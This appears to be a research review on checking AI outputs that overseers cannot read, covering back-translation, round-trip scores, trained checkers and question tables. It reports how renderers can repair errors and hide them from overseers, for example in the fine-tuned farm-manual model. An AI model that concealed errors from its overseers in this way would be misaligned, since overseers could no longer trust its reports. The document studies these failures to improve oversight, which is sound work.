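# Checking AI outputs that the overseer cannot read: translations, formal statements and other intermediate forms

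## The problem and the parts of a check

AI systems now produce a lot of work that the people responsible for it cannot read. A nurse has to hand out discharge instructions in Albanian. A mathematician receives a theorem in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. An office manager asks a plain question and gets a database query. These people still have to accept or reject the output, and they usually do so by looking at a substitute, such as a translation back into their own language, a sample of the rows that the query returns, or a description in ordinary words. The check is reliable only to the extent that the substitute accurately reflects the output.

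*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes an experiment based on an everyday version of the problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an English speaker who knows almost no Spanish wants to pass on official English guidelines to a neighbour who reads Spanish. The English speaker can share a machine translation as it is or hold it back until someone bilingual has reviewed it.

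Reading the Spanish more carefully will not help her. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* that people usually turn to machine translation because they don't know one of the two languages. For the same reason, they cannot judge the translation. A rare mistake can matter a great deal. Deng and colleagues cite a hospital instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient had spoken with the kidney doctor. Google Translate's Chinese version told the patient to keep taking it.

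In such a check, the *producer* is the AI system that made the output, here the translation system, and the *output* is the Spanish text. The *overseer* is the person or system that must accept or reject the output. Since this overseer cannot read Spanish, a *renderer* turns the output into an *intermediate form*, a readable or machine-checkable object that she examines in place of the output or alongside it. If the renderer translates the Spanish into English, the intermediate form is a *back-translation*. She can compare it with the English original herself or use a *checker*, a system that compares two texts or objects and reports the differences.

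Some tools skip the intermediate form. *Quality estimation* scores a translation automatically from the source text, without a human reference translation, and gives the overseer a number or a few highlighted words. These assess the translation but don't show her what it says, so she has no grounds for disagreeing with the assessment.

### Two questions

An overseer who approves an output by reading an intermediate form makes two judgements, which are easy to confuse. The matching question is whether the form has the same content as the output. The acceptance question is whether that content is acceptable. She can use her own judgement on the acceptance question because she can read the form, but the matching question also depends on the output, which she cannot read.

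Either one can be wrong while the other is right. Deng and colleagues recount that in 2017 Facebook's translation system turned a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. No AI system wrote the post, but the problem has the same structure. "Attack them" is alarming, so the judgement about the translated words was reasonable, but the man hadn't written those words. The kidney instruction is the opposite case. An accurate back-translation of the Chinese would have contained "keep taking", and an overseer who compared it with the original would have had a very good chance of catching the mistake.

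The criteria for an acceptable output depend on the kind of output. In *Explainable Machine Translation*, Ranta (2017) lists two things to verify in a translation: that it is a valid expression of the target language, and that it has the same meaning as the input. A mathematician checking a formal theorem wants to know whether it is the theorem she had in mind. An essay or a piece of advice may have no original to compare it with, so the overseer has to ask whether it is true and safe to act on.

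Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, distinguish tasks such as translation, where the input wholly or largely determines what the output should contain, from free text generation, where a prompt only guides the output. In the first kind of task, an error is a mismatch between input and output, whether or not the content is true, so a perfect translation of bad medical advice contains no errors. In free text generation, it is much less clear what an error is. Rendering belongs with translation even when the output being rendered is free text, because the renderer has that output as a definite input. So the matching question has a fairly clear standard even where people would argue for a long time over the acceptance question.

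### How a form can go wrong

An intermediate form is *faithful* if it adds nothing to what the output says and distorts none of it. It is *complete* if it includes everything in the output that bears on the overseer's decision. A back-translation may therefore lose the difference between two Spanish words for "tablet" and still be complete for someone deciding whether the dose is right.

Huidrom and Belz compared fifteen schemes for annotating errors in generated text and found near-total agreement on the top-level types: omission, addition and substitution. This report uses the term *distortion* for substitution, where the form includes something from the output but gets it wrong. An omission breaks completeness if the missing part matters to the decision, while additions and distortions break faithfulness.

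Suppose the English original is "Take one tablet once a day with food. Do not drive after taking it." The table gives one constructed example of each error, and of a fourth kind that can occur only when the output is already wrong.

| Error | The Spanish output | The back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Correct | Take one tablet once a day with food. |
| Addition | Correct | Take one tablet once a day with food. Do not drive or drink alcohol after taking it. |
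| Distortion | Correct | Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not drive after taking it. |
| Concealed error | Wrong: "Tome una tableta once al día con comida", then a correct driving warning | Take one tablet once a day with food. Do not drive after taking it. |

In the last row, the producer has left the English word "once" in the Spanish sentence, where it means eleven. The sentence is ungrammatical, and a patient could read it as eleven tablets a day. A renderer that favours sensible English may well produce "once a day", and the back-translation then matches the original word for word. This is a *concealed error*, an error in the output that the renderer repairs or drops, so that the intermediate form looks correct.

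The outcomes in the first three rows do much less harm than the concealed error, which leads the overseer to share a dangerous translation. When the Spanish is fine but the English looks off, she sends a good translation for a review it did not need. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, or wrong advice about it, because an aid made it look right. An aid that causes over-reliance can leave the overseer worse off than no aid, since without one she might have asked a Spanish speaker.

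How much the overseer should worry about concealed errors depends on the renderer. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) argue in *ASKQE* that a high-quality translation system is unlikely to mask errors when it translates back, and that at worst it adds new ones, which makes the overseer too cautious. This argument assumes that the renderer translates a faulty sentence as written. It seems weakest where the fault is easy to correct, as with "once", or where the producer and renderer have learned the same mistake.

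Omission, addition and distortion also describe the output's own errors against its source, so it matters which two texts a claim is about. To test their method, Ki and colleagues deliberately put errors into correct translations. In their worked Spanish examples, a sentence about research into a vaccine or an antiviral treatment loses the vaccine, a list of common symptoms gains muscle pain, and "pain" becomes "pleasure". These errors are in the output, so a faithful and complete back-translation would reproduce all of them.

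### Whether the form or the output comes first

In the cases so far, the output came first and the renderer worked from it. The form can also come first. Someone makes it, the overseer approves it, and a trusted procedure generates the output from it.

Grammar trees are the main example. Grammatical Framework is a programming language for multilingual grammars. Its grammars turn an abstract tree, a structure of function names, into a sentence in each language they cover. They can also parse a sentence back into a tree, as *A Multilingual Semantic Wiki Based on Attempto Controlled English and Grammatical Framework* (2013) explains. Ranta proposes delivering the tree with the translation as a certificate. He considers going from tree to text "correct by construction" but going from text to tree uncertain, because one sentence can have several trees and the grammar does not cover everything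 people write.

When the overseer approves a back-translation, she approves an English text, and her approval carries over to the Spanish only if the renderer handled that particular Spanish text correctly. Many different Spanish texts, some of them wrong, could have led to the same reassuring English, so the matching question comes up again with every output. If she approves a tree instead, the procedure determines the Spanish. If the grammar's Spanish rules are sound, every sentence they generate expresses its tree, so experts can settle the matching question once for the rules instead of once per text. There is also no finished output whose errors a renderer could hide.

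A wrong entry in the grammar's Spanish dictionary will still cause an error in every text that uses the word. The overseer must be able to read the tree or rely on an English sentence that the same grammar generates from it. Two trees can also produce the same sentence, so the overseer may approve one meaning while the Spanish reader takes the other. The acceptance question remains entirely open, because a tree can accurately express the wrong instruction.

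The assurance a check gives depends more on the trusted procedure than on the order of events. If an output is in a formal language, explicit rules cover the whole language, so a rule-based renderer can convert the output into a form the overseer can read without guessing. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, describes such a renderer, which turns formal mathematics into ordinary mathematical prose. He notes that a large language model can do the same job but can hallucinate. Ordinary Spanish has no complete set of rules, so a back-translation from it cannot come with the same assurance.

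### Kinds of intermediate form

Forms differ in what they keep of the output. A *translated* form, such as a back-translation or a prose version of a formal theorem, is supposed to keep all the content and change only the language. It is the easiest kind to read, but Deng and colleagues warn that neural translation systems are especially good at producing fluent text even when it fails to convey the meaning of the source.

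*Symbolic* forms, such as grammar trees and formal statements, are more exact but harder to read. A system can produce formal statements by *autoformalization*, the automatic conversion of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language such as Lean. Machines can compare and check symbolic forms, but the overseer may find them as hard to read as the original output. This is a problem of *legibility*, which is how well a given reader can follow a text, whether or not the text is true.

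A *compressed* form leaves things out by design. Examples include summaries and the question-and-answer tables that Ki and colleagues showed to some of their participants. To make such a table, a model writes questions about the English original and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. The overseer then looks for answers that differ. The table omits anything the questions don't cover. It also inherits any fault in the back-translation, so an error concealed there is concealed in the table too. Compression is more drastic when a sentence or two of English describes an *activation*, the list of numbers that a neural network holds at one layer and position while it computes.

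*Behavioural* forms show what an output does, such as the rows a database query returns from a few small example databases. The overseer doesn't need to understand the query, but she learns how it behaves only on the chosen examples. A rough equivalent for written instructions is teach-back, the clinical practice of asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words.

### Evidence from outside the form

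However long the overseer studies a form, the form alone cannot answer the matching question. She needs evidence from somewhere else.

The most direct source is a *bilingual reader*, a person who can read both the output and the overseer's language, and so can answer the matching question and often much of the acceptance question. Research on hospital discharge instructions relies on such readers. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters evaluate a model's translations of 100 instructions. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) gave Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese versions to professional medical translators, who scored them for meaning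 and possible harm without knowing which tool had produced each one. But bilingual readers can be hard to find. A family doctor told Deng and colleagues about waiting on hold for fifteen minutes at six in the morning for an interpreter of a rarer language, then using Google Translate.

An *independent system*, either a second renderer or a checker from another maker, is cheaper. Agreement between two systems is evidence that the output is right to the extent that they would have made different mistakes. If they were trained on much the same text, they may both read "once" as the English word.

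In formal mathematics, the *proof kernel*, the small core program of a proof system, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Its acceptance is about as strong as evidence gets, but it only shows that the statement as written has been proved. The formal theorem may differ from the one in the original prose, and Ranta explains that no program can settle whether the two match, because ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition to compare against. *Execution*, running a program or query and looking at the results, also gives strong evidence, but only about the inputs that someone tried.

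The last kind is *reconstruction*, which means giving a system the form without the output, having it rebuild the output, and comparing the result with the real one. This makes a *round trip*, which converts an object into another form and back, then compares the result with the original. To check a tree that a parser has guessed from a source sentence, Ranta generates a sentence from the tree and compares it with the source. A failed reconstruction suggests that the form lost something or that the rebuilding system was not capable enough. A successful one is harder to interpret, because the system may have filled gaps from general knowledge or picked up cues that a human reader of the form would miss.

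All of this evidence can be about either a procedure or a single output. Ranta takes this distinction from the study of algorithms, where one can prove a whole program correct or have it issue a certificate with each answer. A hundred well-translated discharge instructions are evidence about the translation system. They make the next translation more likely to be right, but nobody has read that one yet. According to Wu and colleagues, US health care rules require evidence about the single output, in the form of a review of the translation by a qualified human translator.

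## Back-translation and what a round trip can show

In a back-translation check, the producer turns a source text *x* into the output *y*, the renderer turns *y* back into *x′*, and the overseer or a program compares *x′* with *x*. A program usually reports a single similarity score. The comparison doesn't involve *y*, so the overseer has to infer what the Finnish or Spanish output means from two English texts.

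Researchers also use round trips through formal mathematics and through a network's activations, but back-translation is decades old and its faults are better known.

The check needs an original text *x* to compare with the back-translation *x′*. Suppose an overseer asks an AI system for a safety notice in Finnish about a new hay rake, and the system composes it directly in Finnish. Her request is not a text that the Finnish is supposed to match, so she has no *x*. She can read *x′* and judge whether its advice is sensible, but nothing will alert her if the renderer has corrected a mistake in the Finnish. If the Finnish notice lacks a warning, *x′* will lack it too but still read fluently, and she will notice only if she knows enough about rakes.

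She could regain a comparison in two ways. The system could write the notice in English first and then translate it, which turns the task into ordinary translation. Or the loop could start at *y*, with a second system translating *x′* back into Finnish and a program comparing the result, *y′*, with *y*. That loop might catch repairs that the usual one can't. In the earlier Spanish example, where the renderer turned a stray "once" into "once a day", the phrase would probably come back as "una vez al día", which doesn't match the faulty original. But a correct sentence can also come back in different words, and the overseer can't read either version to tell whether a mismatch comes from a repair or a rewording.

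### Why neither result settles the matter

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives examples from the free translation websites of the time. One of them, Babelfish, translated "tit for tat" literally as "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then translated that back into "tit for tat". The danger of using one system for both legs is that any wrong pairing of words it applies in both directions cancels out, so the back-translation *x′* matches the original *x* however bad the translation *y* is.

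Using a different system for the return translation avoids that problem, but the second system can still repair errors. Translation systems learn from many sensible sentences, so when *y* contains something odd, the most likely English sentence is often still a sensible one. In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) give the example of a translation that shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim". The return system expands it to the full name, so the overseer doesn't see that anything was missing.

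A bad *x′* doesn't prove that *y* is bad either. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that Somers considered quite acceptable, apart from a possible error of gender. The back-translation was "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." An overseer who saw only the English would blame the Italian. Even two human translators wouldn't reproduce the original word for word, so some difference between *x* and *x′* is normal.

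Some invented figures illustrate the effect of these two faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translated sentences are wrong, the renderer repairs 40% of those errors in the back-translation, and the overseer notices the rest. She gets 30 real alerts and misses 20 wrong sentences. If 4% of the 950 correct sentences also come back distorted enough to alarm her, she gets another 38 alerts that are false, for a total of 68.

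A bilingual reader must then check 68 sentences and clear 38 of them, which is still much less work than reading 1,000. The overseer can't catch the 20 repaired errors by comparing more carefully, because *x′* has no errors in those cases.

Of the 932 sentences without an alert, 20 are wrong, or about 2.1%, compared with 5% before the check. In general, if *p* is the share of sentences that are wrong, *r* the share of errors that the renderer repairs and *a* the rate of false alerts, the share of wrong sentences among those that pass is

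*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

If the renderer repairs no errors, the error rate among the sentences she keeps is zero. If it repairs every error, the rate is about 5.2%, slightly worse than the 5% she started with, because the false alerts remove only good sentences. The formula also assumes that she notices every difference that survives the round trip, but real readers may miss some.

An overseer who wants to rely on back-translation therefore needs to know *r*. Most research on round trips has instead measured whether round-trip scores rank translation systems correctly.

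### Round-trip scores as a measure of quality

Somers used five free online systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back. He scored both the forward translations and the round trips with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference text. If round trips were informative, a system with a good forward score should also have had a good round-trip score. The correlation between the two scores was −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Another measure of word overlap gave a correlation of 0.61, which he still considered far too low to be useful.

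The round-trip score was often better than the forward score, and the gap was widest where the forward translation was worst. He attributes this to the systems translating word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence. Translating back word for word then recovers most of the original vocabulary. One sentence that went through German came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us", but it kept about two thirds of the original's words, which raised its BLEU score.

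In a second experiment, he asked whether round trips could at least show which texts are easy to translate. He compared *Goldilocks*, Canadian weather bulletins and tourist phrases with harder material from tourist-office websites and the European Parliament. The forward BLEU scores separated the easy texts from the hard ones to some extent, but all six texts looked about equally difficult by their round-trip scores.

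Somers concluded that round trips were good for nothing, but cautioned that he had used only automatic scores and wanted to repeat the work with people rating the translations. In *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, van Zaanen and Zwarts also rejected the method. According to Moon and colleagues, these two papers marked the end of its frequent use for evaluating translation systems.

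Moon and colleagues thought the scores were part of the problem. One of their sentences, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". The meaning is intact, but BLEU ranked the sentence 1,947th out of 1,997. They replaced BLEU with scores that compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of words or sentences. The sentence then ranked near the middle.

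Moon and colleagues tested the new scores on translations that systems had submitted to WMT 2019, an annual evaluation of machine translation. They sent each translation back through Google Translate, averaged the round-trip scores for each system and compared the averages with human ratings of the submitted translations. For translation from English into eight languages, the average correlation was 0.22 with BLEU and 0.65 with BERTScore, one of the embedding scores. The BERTScore correlations ranged from 0.07 for Chinese to 0.97 for Kazakh. They suggest that the high values arise where the competing systems differ widely in quality, which makes the systems easy to rank. When they kept only the best few systems, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below.

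Those results are for whole systems. For single sentences, the average agreement with human judgements was 0.27 for translation out of English and 0.12 for translation into English. Scores that can use a human reference translation do better than this on single sentences, but still poorly. The lower, sentence-level figures are the relevant ones because the overseer is checking a single sentence.

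Round trips can also distinguish systems that the usual scores rate as similar. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (Frontull and Moser, 2024) compared three ways of producing artificial training data for Ladin, a language with around 30,000 speakers in the Italian Dolomites. All three led to comparable translation quality, but their round-trip results differed. The differences may come from faults that the scores missed or from the translation back into the original language.

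### The 2026 benchmarks

Large language models have brought the method back. Judging a leading model's Quechua directly requires a judge who is good at Quechua, but after a round trip the judge only has to compare two English texts. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) introduces Lost in Translation, a benchmark built on this idea. It sends 200 short texts through eight chains of four languages each. One chain runs from English through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani and back to English. A language model then lists the differences between the first and last English texts, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes with a score of at least 80.

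On the three chains of widely used languages, the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, passed 97% of the time. On the two chains with the least-resourced languages, it passed 59% of the time, and the next-best model passed 32% of the time. Because each chain has five translation steps, a failure doesn't show which language caused it, as Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge.

Their evidence from human judgement comes from LMArena, a website where users rate models' answers to their queries. They tested six model configurations (three models, each with and without extended reasoning) on single round trips through seven major languages. The ranking by round-trip score correlated with the users' ranking at 0.94, whereas the ranking by a translated mathematics test correlated at −0.09. With six items, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. This is encouraging, but the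 sample is small and doesn't include the four-language chains. LMArena users also reward many things besides faithful translation. Nobody in this comparison read the intermediate translations to check whether they were good when the round trip was.

Skorobogat and colleagues address Somers's objection. They built a further set from 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and similar traps, and found that models ranked almost the same on it as on the main benchmark. Inspecting translations by hand, they saw that stronger models often kept an awkward phrase awkward when translating back, which they attribute to the instruction to translate faithfully. They conclude that such models largely overcome the old criticisms. The inspection supports this conclusion better than the rankings do, because both rankings come from round trips and a model that often repaired its own errors would rank high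 on both.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) is a second benchmark with round trips through 29 languages. Its judge is a panel of language models from three providers, validated against professional annotators. A better judge makes the comparison of *x* with *x′* more trustworthy, but it doesn't check *y* either. The benchmark's other main test gives more reason to doubt that a renderer will expose bad text. Linguists wrote sentences that depend on points of grammar that English lacks, and models had to decide whether each sentence was correct. Models that translated competently were often close to chance, and they tended to err by accepting ungrammatical sentences.

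### Farm manuals with planted errors

Measuring how often a renderer repairs errors requires knowing where the errors are. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) inserted the errors himself. He used a set of operator manuals for farm machinery from one manufacturer, the Kverneland Group, each in 16 to 26 languages. Standards call for competent people to review every translation, so a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers. Oksanen wanted to know whether automatic checks could help one technical expert who reads only English.

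He took the published translations of two of the manuals, in 24 languages, and changed one detail at a time, leaving the English unchanged. This gave 5,332 wrong passages of six kinds. He used simple rules to change the numbers and units, and a language model to make the other changes. The other ten manuals were used for training.

The renderer was EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, an open model for European languages that is small by current standards. Oksanen tested it before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of texts. He fine-tuned it on about 198,000 passages from the ten manuals, each in another language and paired with its English version. In both tests, he prompted the model to translate exactly and not to "correct, complete or improve the content".

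He also trained a separate copy of the model as a checker. It reads the English and the translation together and answers either "Same meaning." or "Check:" followed by the difference. Its training examples were about 8,300 correct pairs and 9,000 pairs with a planted error. The table's back-translation figures are the percentages of errors still visible in the resulting English, according to automatic rules that looked for the planted value. The checker's figures are the percentages of errors it flagged. The figures after training are averages over three training runs.

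| Planted error | Example | Back-translation, untrained | Back-translation, trained | Checker, untrained | Checker, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 hours becomes 300 hours | 97 | 93 | 26 | 85 |
| Unit | 85 Nm becomes 85 N | 100 | 88 | 15 | 62 |
| Opposite word | "switch off" becomes "switch on" | 70 | 60 | 17 | 93 |
| Weakened obligation | "must" becomes "should" | 94 | 30 | 20 | 96 |
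| Removed negation | "must not" becomes "may" | 85 | 66 | 28 | 98 |
| Removed condition | "after cleaning" disappears | 54 | 56 | 3 | 97 |
| All six kinds | | 81 | 65 | 19 | 91 |

Fine-tuning made the back-translator worse at showing errors, especially weakened obligations. In one passage, the English is that used oil "must be collected and disposed of", but the altered Estonian means only that it should be. The fine-tuned model returned "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company", so an English reader would not see that the obligation had been weakened. Fine-tuning raised the share of weakened obligations that the model restored to "must" from 3% to 62%, and another 8% came back garbled. Oksanen also compared a sample of back-translations with the two possible English versions himself, without knowing which model had produced them. He saw the weakened obligation in all nine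 from the original model and in none of the nine from the fine-tuned one.

The figures for removed conditions are unreliable. Oksanen could see the removal in all 19 back-translations he read, but the automatic rules agreed with him in only 42% of them, so he doesn't interpret that row.

The fine-tuned model was the better translator by the usual measures. Its score rose from 80.0 to 84.9 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and from 50.9 to 70.7 on chrF, which counts shared strings of characters. A manufacturer choosing a back-translation model by these scores would have picked the one that conceals more errors. Most of the gain came from passages close to the training text. Such passages are common in this field because new manuals reuse much of the old ones. On new passages, COMET rose by less than a point. The share of back-translations that copied the official English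 word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%.

A back-translator that recites the official English is useless for checking, because it reproduces *x* whatever *y* says. Before seeing any results, Oksanen predicted that fine-tuning would increase concealment most in passages close to the training text, and it did. In those passages, the fine-tuned model restored 71–73% of weakened obligations, depending on the training run. In new passages it restored 37–49%, up from 3% before fine-tuning, so memorizing sentences can't be the whole explanation. The model also seems to have learned how manuals usually sound. In 40% of the training pairs where the English contains an obligation such as "must", the other language expresses it differently, for instance with a plain imperative. From such pairs, a model learns to write "must" whether or not the source text contains an equivalent. Longer training increased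 concealment, and an overtrained version revealed only 17% of weakened obligations.

These results qualify two of the more hopeful arguments for back-translation. Ki and colleagues argued that a high-quality translation system is unlikely to mask errors when it translates back. The original EuroLLM partly fits that view. It left most errors visible, although it lost 30% of the opposite words. But the fine-tuned model had higher quality scores and masked far more errors. Skorobogat and colleagues attribute the honesty of strong models to the instruction to translate faithfully, but here an explicit instruction didn't prevent the repairs. Their models were much larger and didn't have this kind of fine-tuning, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that an overseer should use a strong general system as the renderer and avoid one trained on the documents it has to check.

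The comparison between *x′* and *x* can also fail. As a second way to compare them, Oksanen used Clef, a model that Cloudflare released in 2026 to choose between fixed answers. Clef classified most pairs of "must" and "should" as having the same meaning. It therefore missed many errors that the original model had left visible, and fine-tuning appeared to have made almost no difference. A score that tolerates rewording, as the embedding scores do, also needs to detect when a single changed word alters the meaning.

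### Reading both texts with a trained checker

Because the checker receives *y* itself, back-translation cannot hide an error from it. The checker was useless before training, but afterwards it flagged 91% of the planted errors. It improved most on changed words. The test errors of that kind came from a different language model than the training errors, so the checker had learned more than the patterns in one model's errors.

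The checker did worse with numbers and units. In training, Oksanen had doubled numbers, halved them or multiplied them by 1.5, but in the tests he changed single digits or made numbers ten times larger or smaller. The checker found at least 86% of the numbers that had become ten times larger but, depending on the training run, only 4–55% of those that had become ten times smaller. It never detected a change from Nm to N in a tightening torque. When it flagged a unit, its explanation quoted the values correctly only 39–74% of the time.

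An ordinary program can check numbers and units better. Oksanen wrote a rule check that compares them across the two texts. It caught every planted change to a number or unit and flagged only 0.8% of the unaltered passages, but it also flagged 38% of a set of harmless rewrites, such as a different thousands separator or "N·m" for "Nm". Together, the rule check and the checker found 97% of the errors other than removed conditions, and flagged 4% of unaltered passages and 39% of the harmless rewrites.

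These detection rates come from errors that Oksanen planted in sentences that otherwise followed the published translation. To test the alerts on real text, he ran the checker on all 500 unaltered Finnish passages of one manual and read the 20 it flagged. Only one contained a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". The checker had misread "tulee", a normal Finnish way of stating an obligation, as "should" in ten of the others. It had reported a missing negation in the remaining nine, where the Finnish made the same point in a positive or restrictive form.

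An alert rate of 4% therefore meant something different here than in the invented example, where one sentence in twenty was wrong and 30 of 68 alerts were real. If only 5 of the 1,000 sentences in that example had been wrong, the same rates would have given 3 real alerts among about 43. A careful human translation probably has few errors, so most alerts will be false even if the checker is good. Oksanen also read 20 passages that the checker had passed. One contained an added word and another was a mismatched pair in his data, so a pass did not guarantee a match.

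The study covers one manufacturer and one small model, and only the Finnish alerts were checked by a human. The two training procedures differed in both data and aims, so the study can't show why one concealed errors and the other found them. Still, they had opposite effects in all 24 languages. Oksanen proposes sending every alert to a competent translator and still giving passages without alerts the review that the standards require. He hasn't tested this. He also suggests that translations by a large language model might follow the English more closely than human ones do and so cause fewer false alerts. But they may contain more omissions and additions, and his checker wasn't trained on those, except for removed conditions.

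## Questions, error marks and how readers use them

Even when a back-translation reproduces every error, it helps only if the overseer notices them. A missing "not" is easy to overlook in a page of instructions. Several aids are meant to make such differences easier to notice. Some break the comparison into questions, and others replace it with a score, coloured marks or a short assessment by a language model. Researchers have tested whether these aids help physicians and ordinary English speakers make better decisions.

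### From a sentence to a table of questions

Ki and colleagues developed AskQE to make question-and-answer tables. OpenAI's GPT-4o first lists the separate facts in a source sentence, and a smaller model discards those that don't follow from the sentence, about one in seven. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, then writes questions about the remaining facts, typically three or four per sentence, and answers them once from the source and once from the back-translation.

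Answering the questions directly from the foreign text would avoid the back-translation, which can hide errors. Ki and colleagues tried this, but it was worse at separating minor errors from critical ones.

Suppose the source is "Patients with mild symptoms should not go to the hospital." One translation omits the "not", and another keeps it but adds "or call a doctor". If the back-translations reproduce these errors, the answers might look as follows.

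| Question | Source | "Not" dropped | "Or call a doctor" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should patients with mild symptoms go to the hospital? | No | Yes | No |
| Which patients should not go to the hospital? | Those with mild symptoms | Those with mild symptoms | Those with mild symptoms |
| What should patients with mild symptoms avoid? | Going to the hospital | Going to the hospital | Going to the hospital or calling a doctor |

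Only the yes-or-no question exposes the missing "not". The other two assume that patients shouldn't do something, and a model that looks for the nearest matching phrase will find the same phrase even if the sentence means the opposite. A more careful model might reply that the text doesn't contain the answer. In the COVID-19 texts that Ki and colleagues used, 15.7% of the questions were about whether something was true. A sentence with three questions may easily have none of that kind, although an open question such as "What should these patients do?" could also reveal the reversal.

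None of the questions is about doctors, because the source doesn't mention any. The added phrase appears in the table only because it happens to lengthen an answer. If the addition had been a separate sentence, such as "Antibiotics will help", all the answers would have matched.

AskQE can also reduce the table to a single score, the average similarity of the answers:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ *D*(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*)

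Here *N* is the number of questions, *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two answers to question *i*, and *D* measures how similar they are. One choice for *D* is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many words the answers share. With F1, the translation without "not" scores 0.67 because two of its three answers match perfectly, and the one with the added phrase scores 0.89. An overseer who sees "No" beside "Yes" will probably stop, but she has much less reason to stop if she sees only a score of 0.67.

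### AskQE's own tests

Ki and colleagues first tested the method by having GPT-4o plant errors in correct Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese translations. The average F1 score was 0.815 for translations with misspellings and 0.496 for those with an altered meaning. Additions that changed the meaning also lowered the score. The method had difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", and with additions that only spelled out what the context implied.

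The scores differed much less on real errors. Ki and colleagues tested these with medical texts in which professional translators had marked the mistakes of translation systems. The average F1 score fell from 0.736 for the mildest category of error to 0.688 for critical errors. The order is right, but the gap is too small for one sentence's score to be very informative. AskQE's ranking of the translations had a correlation of at most 0.265 with the translators' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. This was still higher than the correlations for the other automatic measures tested.

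They also simulated the overseer's decision with a program that accepted or rejected each translation by its score. The correct choice was to reject any translation with a major or critical error. The program chose correctly 75.75% of the time with AskQE's scores, 68.85% with a score that compares the source directly with the back-translation, and 63.77% with *xCOMET*, a widely used quality-estimation model.

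Those figures look less impressive beside a simpler rule from the same test. The rule rejected a translation when the number of mismatched answers exceeded a fixed limit, and with a limit of five it was right 74.19% of the time. The average translation had only 3.4 questions, so the rule must have accepted nearly all of them. Accepting every translation would probably have done about as well as AskQE. With a limit of one mismatch, accuracy fell to 42.16%, which suggests that many answers differ for harmless reasons. An overseer who treats every mismatch as an error will reject many good translations.

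### Scores, marks and written assessments

A quality-estimation model learns from translations that people have rated, then predicts the rating of a new translation from the source and the output. xCOMET also marks predicted errors in the output and grades each as minor, major or critical. The marks are on the foreign text, so an overseer who can't read Spanish learns from a marked Spanish word only that something may be wrong there.

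A general language model can put its assessment of a translation into words. For their study of sharing decisions, Ki and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the English text and its Spanish translation and asked it to evaluate the translation in fewer than three sentences. The explanations averaged 46 words and could describe errors in plain English, but the overseer still had to trust the model's assessment.

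Highlights can also cover both languages, as Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) show in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*. They use a model that scores how closely two sentences agree in meaning. A program pairs up corresponding phrases, deletes one pair at a time and checks how far the score rises. If it rises, the deleted pair was probably part of the mismatch. In one of their examples, the English has "national anthem" where the French has "chant patriotique", a patriotic song. The program highlights the pair whose removal raises the score most, with a preference for short phrases, and repeats the search on what is left.

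With these highlights, an overseer who reads only English could see which English words are in doubt, but not what replaced them. Briakou and colleagues tested 40 people who knew both English and Portuguese, rather than readers of English alone, and had them look for serious errors with or without highlights. Readers without highlights caught 54% of the reversed meanings that the researchers had planted, and readers with highlights caught 72%. Some readers complained of false marks, and others worried that they would pay less attention to unmarked text.

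### More confidence, same quality

The first of three experiments with people who couldn't read the output involved writing messages. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian. They typed a request in English, such as a note to a hotel, watched the translation appear and could reword the English until they were satisfied. For each form, the software offered some combination of a back-translation, red marks on suspect words and suggested paraphrases. Participants rated their confidence in the result from 1 to 5, and native speakers later rated the translations on another five-point scale.

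The back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points but made no significant difference to quality. With only the back-translation, participants' average confidence was 4.15 and average quality was 4.24. With only the red marks, confidence was 2.84 and quality was 4.13.

Rewording sometimes helped. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", which came out in Czech as teaching a son who is an Englishman, and fixed it by changing "English" to "English language". Another replaced "has expired" with "out of date" and got a worse translation. Speed may also have affected confidence, since participants had about as much confidence in a fast Czech system as in a slower one that produced better translations.

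These results don't prove that back-translation misled anyone, because the translations averaged 4.19 out of 5, which left little to improve and gave participants some reason to feel confident. The weak correlation between confidence and quality, only 0.14, is more worrying. Participants felt surer but were not much better at telling which translations deserved their confidence. Deng and colleagues warn more generally that extra information can raise trust just by being there, even when it suggests that the system is wrong.

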